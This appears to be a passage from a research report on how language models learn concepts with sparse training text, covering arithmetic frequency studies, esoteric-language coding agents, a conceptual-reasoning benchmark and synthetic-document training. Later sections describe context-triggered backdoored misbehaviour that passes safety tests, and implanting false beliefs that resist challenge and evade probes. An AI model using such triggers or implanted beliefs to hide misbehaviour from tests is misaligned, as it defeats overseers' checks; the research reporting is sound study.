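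Thin coverage is unlikely to explain these failures, because textbooks and websites discuss nearly all of the concepts at length. The gap might be wider for a thinly covered concept like quorum drift, but the study didn't compare such concepts with well-covered ones. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat on newer ones.

### Rare numbers

Multiplication has an exact definition, so a model that has learned the method should handle 23 × 18 about as well as 24 × 18. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, did not. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appeared in GPT-J's training text and asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it answered 35.9 percent correctly. Its accuracy was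 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth, even though the rarer numbers still appeared millions of times.

The gap was smaller where the method was easier. It was 16.8 points for addition, and with eight examples it disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply regardless of how often they appear.

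Models have since become much better at arithmetic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models correctly multiply numbers of up to eight digits more than half the time, although all models fail at fifteen digits. There are about 8 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, more than 500 times the number of tokens used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model, so models that get most of these problems right can't have memorised the answers.

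The remaining errors also look like failed calculations. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small open models, which solved between 25 and 61 percent. Accuracy fell as the problems required more carrying. When one Qwen model got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent by chance. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that models represent numbers very precisely, and that the remaining imprecision explains much of their error in elementary arithmetic.

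None of these later studies tested whether common numbers still have an advantage, so a weaker form of the effect may remain. But the 2022 result is no longer good evidence that models can't learn a general method from text.

### Documents that show how

If a model has learned a method, the answers it produces with that method should depend on different training documents than the facts it recalls. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

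The direct way to measure a document's influence is to delete it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the effect:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here L is the loss on the document and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. The gradients ∇L and ∇f describe how L and f would change if the parameters moved slightly. H describes how the total training loss curves around the current parameters, and so how far the parameters would move if the document counted for more in training. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

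Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents this way for every question. The 500 most influential documents included one with the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. On the mathematical questions, they found the answer among the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Answers to steps of many arithmetic problems appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had less influence.

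The influential documents for mathematics often showed a method instead. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or a formula for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answer to each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents.

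The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may not have included the most influential ones. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the documents they found were clearly relevant. They studied only a few kinds of simple mathematics and ignored the effects of post-training.

A page that works through a slope calculation helps a model with every pair of points, so it covers more questions than a page that gives one person's birthday. But Gu and colleagues found that models learned to calculate slopes only when the examples were frequent enough. Models may even learn some general skills without text about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms improved their later training on language, code and mathematics.

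The useful method for quorum drift is to compare how many changes the reviewers reject with how many are faulty. Pages on quality control and exam marking explain similar comparisons, so a model could learn the method without reading anything about quorum drift, but it would still have to recognise that the method applies there.

### The same problems in rare programming languages

Programming provides a natural experiment, because the same problem can be solved in a very common language or a very rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and five languages that programmers invented mostly for fun. Two of these are Shakespeare, whose programs read like a play, and Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub, the largest public site for code, has about 685,000 projects tagged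 as Python and only 11 tagged as Shakespeare.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2 percent of them in any of the rare languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. Adding three solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

These languages are also difficult by design. Brainfuck has eight commands, so even simple arithmetic takes a long and fragile program. Scores didn't closely follow the number of projects either, since models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. Resemblance to a familiar language seems to help. Sharma and Chopra cite *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025), in which examples raised accuracy in the Python-like language Pyth from 16.7 to 30.8 percent.

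A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in four of the languages, this time as agents that could edit files, run any number of programs, and submit up to three solutions per problem. The table compares the results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

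| Language | GitHub projects | Best score without agent tools | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The public text about these languages was just as scarce, so the improvement came from the model using the little it knew to guess how a command worked, run a program and correct itself.

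The strongest agents also avoided writing directly in the hardest languages. After Claude Opus 4.6 failed a Brainfuck problem with a program it had written directly, it wrote a Python program that generated a much longer Brainfuck program, which passed. When agents were banned from using such generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Much of their success therefore depended on translating the task into a language they could already use well.

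Weaker agents gained little from reading about this strategy. Working code can help a model of middling ability far more than a correct description. With written advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. When the researchers added a small library of working code, with no solutions to the test problems, the two solved 64 and 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library.

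Sharma and colleagues see these languages as stand-ins for companies' private languages and interfaces, which public text doesn't cover either. A program that misuses a command usually fails when the agent runs it, but an essay that misuses a concept such as "quorum drift" produces no error message.

### Going beyond the training text

Small models can fail to extend even a simple idea. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. None of the models learned to solve problems such as 2 + 6 + 0, however long they trained.

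A few examples made a large difference. Once 64 of the 10,000 training problems included zero as a number, a model that had first trained on ordinary English solved more than 60 percent of the test problems. With 1,024 such examples, it solved over 90 percent. The English training helped even though the researchers had removed digits and mathematical symbols from the text. Models without it needed roughly twice as many examples.

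These models received no definition of zero and couldn't write out their reasoning before answering. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is for a small model to discover a concept, but it doesn't test how well a large model can use a definition.

Frontier models have gone much further. Bolton and colleagues cite AI solutions to several conjectures by Paul Erdős, as well as OpenAI's September 2026 proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Mathematicians had worked on that problem for decades, and no training document contained the answer. The models combined what they had learned from text into something new.

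An earlier study of Erdős problems shows Google's Gemini both drawing on obscure text and managing without it. As Sharma and Chopra summarise it, Tony Feng and others used Gemini in January 2026 to examine 700 conjectures that a database listed as open, and they resolved 13. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, while the other eight problems already had published solutions that the database had missed.

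These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat or rearrange explanations it has read. The singleton bound doesn't contradict them, because it covers only arbitrary facts, whereas a theorem follows from its premises.

These results are weaker evidence about thinly covered concepts. The text lacked the solutions but covered the concepts in the problems. Thousands of books and papers define the equations of fluid flow, work through examples and point out common mistakes. Mathematics also has exact definitions and proofs that others can check, so developers can reward a model for correct reasoning during training. Neither the proofs nor the programming tests involved a new, vague term with one short definition, which would be the closest case to quorum drift.

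### What a model can derive

A capable model with the definition of quorum drift could still work out much about it that nobody has written. Suppose 12 of every 100 code changes are faulty, and each of three reviewers has become lax enough to miss half of them. If the reviewers miss faults independently, all three will miss one in eight, and they will unanimously approve 1.5 faulty changes per 100. If they all miss the same faults, they will unanimously approve 6. The calculation needs only ordinary probability, which the corpus explains very well, and it shows why agreement means less when reviewers share weaknesses.

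The model could also recognise clear cases, suggest ways to detect the problem, and compare quorum drift with similar concepts whose definitions it knows. The potemkin results suggest that it may not do these things reliably, even when it has everything it needs. Worked examples in the training text would probably help, as they did with zero, particularly if they included cases that look like quorum drift but aren't.

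Other parts of a concept don't follow from its definition. A model can't deduce how often AI reviewers become more lenient, or whether replacing one of them every month prevents it. Someone has to measure that and publish the result. It also can't deduce that harrowgate later withdrew part of the definition, or that critics objected to the term because an older one already covered the same idea. It could invent plausible objections, but it wouldn't know which ones people had raised or how the term's defenders had replied.

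Whether borderline cases count as quorum drift, such as when only one of three reviewers grows lax, depends on how people agree to use the term. Until someone settles these cases in writing, a model's most accurate answer is that the definition leaves them open.

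## What has been measured on AI safety concepts

AI safety is a good place to look for the effects of thin coverage, because many of its concepts appear only in forum posts and preprints. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid large gambles, partly because a misaligned AI that dislikes risk might accept payment for cooperating instead of trying to rebel. Their sources on making deals with such an AI are seven forum posts, two newsletters and a working paper, all from 2024 or later. They also rely on constant absolute risk aversion, a concept that dates to a 1964 economics article and appears in many textbooks.

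Ten works by different people discuss AI deals, which is far better coverage than quorum drift has, but a model has much less to learn from on AI deals than on risk aversion. Researchers have tested how well models reason about subjects like these, but apparently not whether models know the terms.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The largest set of measurements comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, working with Anthropic. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three benchmarks of what they call conceptual reasoning. The term refers to reasoning about questions with little evidence and no practical way to verify an answer, so people have to rely on arguments.

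The first benchmark, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has 560 texts that each defend a position, 1,461 arguments against those positions, and 2,140 expert ratings of the arguments. Models rate the same arguments. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good, so the benchmark doesn't need to settle the underlying question.

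Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, give an example from an earlier version. The position is that one can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight. Another objection is that the second premise contains the hidden "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

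The overall rating is one of seven. The other six cover how central the disputed point is, how strongly the objection attacks that point, whether the objection's claims are correct, whether it is clear, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it addresses a single issue. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

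Mean squared error penalises a model for rating every argument too generously, but correlation doesn't, provided the model still rates the better ones higher. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a program that gave every objection the average rating, a little over 0.3.

The experts also disagree with one another, so even an excellent judge would score only about 85. To estimate this maximum, four to six people independently rated about fifty arguments and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how convincing a particular intuition was.

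Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and most have no second rating. The score therefore largely measures agreement with one expert. The discussions suggest that her colleagues mostly share her standards, but experts outside this small group might not.

### Boxes, copies and consistent beliefs

The second benchmark, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), covers situations where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

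Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth $11,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box and the other box always adds $1,000. Such problems matter for AI because a model may have to deal with copies of itself, or with people who can predict its behaviour by running it.

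Philosophers disagree about whether causal or evidential decision theory is right, but anyone who understands both can work out what each recommends. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40 percent. Another 130 questions cover a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count towards the score. These attitudes can change without any training on decision theory. After Dhoot and colleagues trained four open models to be more risk-averse, the answers of all four agreed with evidential decision theory somewhat less often.

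ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), the third benchmark, tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other. Models wrote nearly 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types. The researchers checked and approved 567 of them, and only those count towards the Index.

One type of constraint says that a statement must be at least as probable as the same statement combined with another:

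P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose A is "in 2035, AI systems review most new software" and B is "those systems have become more lenient since 2030". A is true in every future where both are true, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. If a model assigns 30 percent to A in one run and 40 percent to A and B together in a separate run, it has failed the check, and we can see the mistake before 2035.

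Passing such a check is weaker evidence, since beliefs can be consistent and completely wrong. A model that answered "50 percent" to everything would also pass this one, though it would fail a check that P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B), because the last two would add up to 100 percent. Using many types of constraint should make passing by accident harder.

### The results in August 2026

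Scores on the Index range from 0 (random guessing) to 100. The estimated ceiling is about 91, because human ratings are too noisy for any model to score 100 on LMCA.

| Benchmark | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Contribution to the overall ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | 85 | 51 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| DTBench | 20% | about 100 | about 20 |
| Whole Index | 100% | about 91 | about 91 |

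Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. If it had a perfect score on DTBench, its weighted average on the other two benchmarks would be 67, where the ceiling is about 89. Claude Fable 5 ranked lower overall but answered 98 percent of the DTBench questions correctly, missing about eight.

Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the LMCA ceiling about a year later, and were very uncertain about ACCoRD. They planned to add new models to the Index's website as companies released them, so 73.6 may no longer be the highest score.

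Some people still considered conceptual reasoning a weak point of AI in late November. williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that this weakness is a large part of what makes current models safe, because it keeps somewhat misaligned models from scheming. On that view, developers should not try to fix it. Cooper and colleagues want models to improve at conceptual reasoning because much of the work of reducing AI risk depends on it.

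The DTBench result shows that a model can learn a subject well even when few people write about it. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, so a model could not have found the answers in older books. Each question describes the situation, and a model that has learned the theories can work out the answer. This fits the earlier evidence that models can derive much of what follows from a definition.

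Newcomb-like problems have much better coverage than quorum drift. Philosophers have published on them since 1969, in many wordings and from opposing sides. Near-perfect scores on DTBench are therefore evidence of how well models learn a concept from a small but careful literature, and only weak evidence of how well they learn a term from one forum post.

The lower LMCA scores are not good evidence that thin coverage causes failures either. The prompt includes both the position and the objection, so a model doesn't have to recall them. Many of the topics are also well covered. Of the 442 positions in the 2025 version, 168 came from books, and the subjects included ethics, politics and philosophy of mind as well as AI safety. The Index combines them into one LMCA score.

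### Too little text or too little feedback

Cooper and colleagues write that AI training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback about whether an answer was right, and that much of the work on AI risk offers neither. In the forum version of the announcement, Cooper adds that safety researchers often have to reason about systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious precedent. Researchers may also have to get some decisions right the first time, without the chance to learn from failure.

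The Index can't separate these two explanations. LMCA differs from DTBench in its topics, its format and whether the answers are verifiable, so a gap between the scores could come from any of these. A better comparison would use only LMCA and compare two contested topics, free will, which has an enormous literature, and AI safety, which has a small one. If models did equally well on both topics, given objections of similar difficulty, a shortage of text would be a poor explanation for their mistakes.

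Some evidence supports the feedback explanation. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without "thinking" modes and found that thinking sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, usually by very little. They suspect that developers had trained thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that the skill did not carry over to philosophy.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested what a small amount of feedback can do by training Qwen 3.6, an open 27-billion-parameter model, on the expert ratings of about 340 LMCA arguments. The model learned to rate each argument with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. The researchers compared its ratings with the experts' on arguments it had not trained on, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the data.

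A model that ranks two objections in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between their expert ratings. If experts rate one objection 0.9 and another 0.2, the penalty for ranking the weaker one higher is 0.7. For objections rated 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty is only 0.02. Training closed about half of the gap in average penalty between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On one of the five divisions, longer training reduced the penalty from 0.111 to 0.053.

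Much of the improvement came from rejecting bad arguments that sounded good. In one test set, the untrained model gave a rating of 0.9 or more to 29 percent of the model-written objections that experts had rated 0.1 or less. After training, it rated none of them that highly. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the objections, so the model had not simply memorised phrases from the training set.

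A few hundred objections contain very little philosophy, so Qwen must already have had much of the knowledge it needed, and the ratings taught it to apply that knowledge more critically. It may also have learned Cooper's standards, which would raise its score without making it better at philosophy. Because LMCA mixes famous topics with niche ones, the experiment can't show whether a model knows enough about a thinly covered safety concept for this kind of training to help.

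### Predicting the experiments in safety papers

A small forum study from 2026 came closer to testing how models use the safety literature. The researchers took four recent papers and hid every experiment except the main one. They asked seven models to predict the missing experiments, with up to 64 proposals per attempt and four attempts per model. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal was essentially the same as a hidden experiment.

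The table shows the results with 64 proposals.

| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | Predicted by the best model, on average | Predicted by Claude Fable 5, on average | Predicted by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model values from a written specification | 8 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their own answers | 12 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 10 |
| How text about AI in pretraining affects alignment | 9 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 7 |
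| Misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts | 7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 |

The fourth paper was by far the hardest. Its main experiment trained models on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. The trained models behaved well on standard test questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea.

All five experiments that no model predicted concerned inoculation prompting. In this technique, developers add a training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be an evil assistant, so that the model connects the behaviour with the prompt and doesn't adopt it generally. In the paper, models trained this way could pass a standard safety test and still misbehave when a prompt contained the right trigger. When the researchers revealed one of these findings, models proposed the most similar remaining experiment in about a quarter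 of runs. In 35 runs, they never proposed either of two others.

The models may have known about inoculation prompting, a niche concept, but not thought to use it without a reminder. But nobody asked them what it is, so the study can't distinguish a model that had never learned the concept from one that knew it and didn't see the connection. The models were also told to propose experiments that would complete the paper as shown, and inoculation prompting was not an obvious next step. Some of their own ideas were sensible, such as having a tester who doesn't know the trigger try to find it in the finished model.

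Readers also disputed the study's check for memorisation, in which the researchers showed each model the shortened paper and asked whether it recognised the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that they recognised the paper on pretraining, so the researchers left both out of that paper's total in the last column. One reader pointed out that Haiku came out in October 2025, before the paper existed, and that Sonnet's training data ended in May 2025. The researchers agreed that both models' answers were probably false.

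They then gave the models only the titles and asked for the authors. No model named any of the pretraining paper's six authors. Three models named four of the five authors on the context-dependent misbehaviour paper, but those four had also written a well-known earlier paper on a similar subject, so the models could have guessed. For the other two papers, the only correct names were the common surnames Li and Wang.

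The reader suggested that a better check would be to ask a model for as many details of a paper as it can give and compare its answer with guesses from a model trained before the paper was published. The reader had informally asked Fable about one of their own older papers, and it could reproduce details of the experiment. Both sides agreed that memorisation probably did not affect the main results.

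The reader was more worried about the small number of papers and attempts. On the first paper, Opus 4.8 averaged 3.0 correct predictions with a margin of error of 1.8, so most differences between models could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 also chose which experiments to hide, was one of the models tested, and judged the answers. Four papers are too few to show whether the fourth was hard because of inoculation prompting or for some other reason.

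### Testing the terms themselves

No published study appears to have tested whether models can define or apply a list of named AI safety terms without being given any text to read. None seems to relate the number of documents about a safety term to how well models understand it. The evidence that more documents and more varied explanations would help models understand these terms comes from experiments on other subjects.

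Researchers could run such a test with existing methods, using an open model with a public training corpus. They would count the documents that mention each term and those that explain it, then ask the model to define the term and classify new cases. Older terms have had more time to accumulate documents and may also be simpler, so the researchers would have to compare terms of similar age and difficulty. Some answers would be hard to mark fairly because researchers don't agree on a definition. For example, a model could give a reasonable definition of "scheming" that differs from the one used for marking.

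Asking each question twice, with and without a good definition in the prompt, would help separate missing knowledge from poor reasoning. Suppose a model correctly classifies 11 of 20 possible cases of quorum drift without the definition and 18 with it. Providing the definition corrects seven of the nine mistakes, and more explanations in the training data might prevent those seven. The other two would remain even if the model had learned the definition perfectly.

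## Rewriting scarce sources into more training text

When a concept has only one good explanation, developers can have a language model rewrite it many times and train on the results, which researchers call synthetic documents. Exact copies would add little, because a model needs varied wording to make full use of a fact. The main difficulty is keeping hundreds of versions of one source from being too similar.

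### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, wanted to teach Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the contents of 265 articles and short books. These came to only 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads an article and lists the important people, places, concepts and other entities in it.
2. For pairs and triples of entities, it reads the article again and writes a text about how they are related.
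3. Llama continues its pretraining on these texts, with some general text mixed in.

A list of n entities gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. If each pair or triple is a writing assignment, ten entities give 165 assignments and twenty give 1,330. The variety comes from the combinations, so it doesn't depend on the model rephrasing the same content in new ways.

EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token in the source. The team then tested Llama on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles without showing it the articles. Accuracy rose from 39.5 percent before the training to 56.2 percent after it, and grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens.

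Training on the original articles left the model slightly worse than before. Simply rewording the articles, using three prompts for easier and harder versions, improved accuracy much more slowly than EntiGraph did. The team stopped at 38 million reworded tokens because the gap was already clear.

EntiGraph adds no facts to the source, so it may seem odd that it helps at all. Yang and colleagues explain that an article may connect A with B in one place and B with C in another. A model trained on the article may learn both connections without learning how A relates to C, whereas an EntiGraph text about A and C spells it out. They turn this into a simplified mathematical model, in which accuracy after t synthetic texts is roughly

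accuracy = p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of connections that the source states, and C reflects how many more follow from them. Some of these connections turn up sooner than others, so the formula sorts them into groups. Group k makes up a share μ(k) of them, and each new text adds a given connection from that group with probability a_k. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero, so the formula implies that the steady rise in accuracy will level off at p + C. The formula fits the measured curve closely.

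### A budget for one explanation

At EntiGraph's ratio, a 5,000-token explanation yields 1.75 million tokens (5,000 × 350). If each text is 500 tokens long, that is 3,500 texts, which would take about 28 entities.

These texts would appear about 130 steps apart if they were spread evenly over the 15.1 trillion tokens that the largest K2-Horizon model trained on. That is close to the 100-step spacing that Chang and colleagues studied, unlike the 21,000 steps between the pages on quorum drift.

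Harrowgate's post is much shorter than 5,000 tokens. If it has 300 tokens and six entities, such as the reviewing systems, their standards and their agreement, EntiGraph would write 35 texts, one for each of the 15 pairs and 20 triples. These would total about 17,500 tokens, which is 58 times the length of the post instead of 350. Further texts would have to reuse the same combinations and would increasingly repeat one another. A short source therefore yields less text, both in total and per source token.

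The number of tokens needed looks manageable even for very many concepts. In the hypothetical list of a million concepts, about 900,000 appeared in ten documents or fewer. Giving each of them 1.75 million tokens would take about 1.6 trillion tokens, or roughly a tenth of the K2-Horizon corpus. But most of these concepts don't have a good 5,000-token explanation to start from, and the added facts would have to share the model's limited capacity.

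### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model that rewrites each document first proposes its own ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a concept to related ones. It then applies each strategy separately, producing a new text each time.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 4 billion words produced by each of several methods. The table shows accuracy on obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia and on questions about companies' financial reports.

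| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Source documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, but with the source document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Active Reading did better even though the synthetic questions covered slightly more of the tested answers. Lin and colleagues credit the greater variety of Active Reading's texts. For the version in the table, they also told the writing model what kind of test to expect, but a model trained on texts written without this hint still scored 63.3 percent on the Wikipedia questions.

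Facts competed with each other when the team added texts about other Wikipedia articles. With 4 and then 16 times as many documents, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. One model, asked who won an award in 2010, named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. Raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text restored accuracy, though the researchers don't know why the ordinary text helped.

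They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5 percent on SimpleQA, compared with 7.3 percent for the original Llama and 17.1 percent for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On two sets of more ordinary questions, WikiExpert improved by only 2 and 4 percentage points.

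WikiExpert was trained on 8 trillion additional tokens, half of them ordinary pretraining text, while the Llama model it is compared with had no additional training. So some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than from Active Reading.

### Rewording at pretraining scale

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on an open trillion-parameter model, compares repetition with rewording more directly. Starting from an early version of the model, the Kimi team trained on Wikipedia text in three ways and measured accuracy on SimpleQA.

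| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewording | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewordings | 1 | 28.9% |

A single rewording produced 70 percent of the total improvement over the original text, and nine more added only 1.5 points. This may be why the team reworded each of its other large collections of factual text at most twice. The prompts asked for different styles and perspectives, so the rewordings changed more than a few words.

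Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested many kinds of rewriting by training a new 1.2-billion-parameter model for each. Half of each model's 21 billion training tokens were rewritten web text and half were original. The best dataset, made by turning web pages into tables with a question about each table, led to an average score of 17.2 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web dataset and 13.5 for the best existing synthetic one.

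Pages rewritten as tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions or mathematical problems also scored higher than the ordinary web text. Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia (13.1) or condensed (13.2) did not, but both scored higher than training only on the original pages (11.8).

A model with just 1.7 billion parameters wrote all 486 billion tokens of the full FinePhrase dataset. Larger writing models usually brought no benefit. However, the benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, reading and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether a model retains a fact that only one page explains. The Kimi comparison is more relevant, although Wikipedia's facts are much better covered than quorum drift.

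### Implanting a belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning goes further than rewriting a source. Researchers describe a world in which some claim is true, have a model write thousands of documents as if they came from that world, and train another model on them. The claim is often false, which makes it easier to tell what the training changed.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they wrote a description of several paragraphs with background and consequences. A model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, wrote them, and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The team mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly because the trained model otherwise tended to mention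 the claim when answering unrelated questions.

The researchers use "belief" to mean that a model treats a claim the way it treats things it learned in ordinary pretraining. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model applied this claim to related questions by asking it to write software for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that had only memorised a sentence about cakes might still give the normal answers.

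The implanted claims usually carried over. Stating the claim in the prompt also worked well on these tests, but directly editing the parameters associated with a fact mostly failed.

The prompt did much worse when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told it that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model pointed out contradictions over four turns. The models trained on documents mostly kept affirming the claim and sometimes produced counterarguments, while the prompted models often dropped it. Up to 1,200 tokens of thinking barely changed the trained models' answers.

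Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states to distinguish implanted false claims from true statements. The classifiers worked for most of the claims, but failed for all those about events after the model's original training data ended and for three of the five about slightly earlier events. These were the most plausible claims, and the model represented them much as it represented true ones.

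Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar limit when they trained models on synthetic documents and then trained them further. The documents affected this later learning predictably when they introduced a new association, but unpredictably when they contradicted an existing one.

### Thick and thin coverage of true claims

In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues tested the variety of documents separately from their number. They kept the total at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the same description.

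Variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but it made a large difference on the indirect tests, such as the oven software. Forty thousand paraphrases taught a model to state a claim but did much less to make it use the claim elsewhere.

The same probably applies to true claims, because the training procedure doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. Training on varied documents that show quorum drift in software reviews, audits and incident reports would make a model more likely to bring it up unprompted than training on paraphrases of harrowgate's definition.

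The trained models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The budget of 1.75 million tokens for a 5,000-token explanation falls within this range. Generating 20 million tokens cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 with one commercial model, or $16 with a cheaper one, so 1.75 million tokens might cost $7 or less. EntiGraph would cost more because it puts the whole source into every prompt.

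A true claim about a new concept should be fairly easy to implant, since it contradicts little that the model has learned. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the claim. The common meanings of "quorum" and "drift" could still interfere.

These numbers come from a short final stage of training in which half of the documents concerned a single claim. The 1.75 million tokens would make up only about one in nine million of a 15.1-trillion-token pretraining corpus, so the model might need many more. The study also tested factual claims rather than the ability to apply a new concept to borderline cases.

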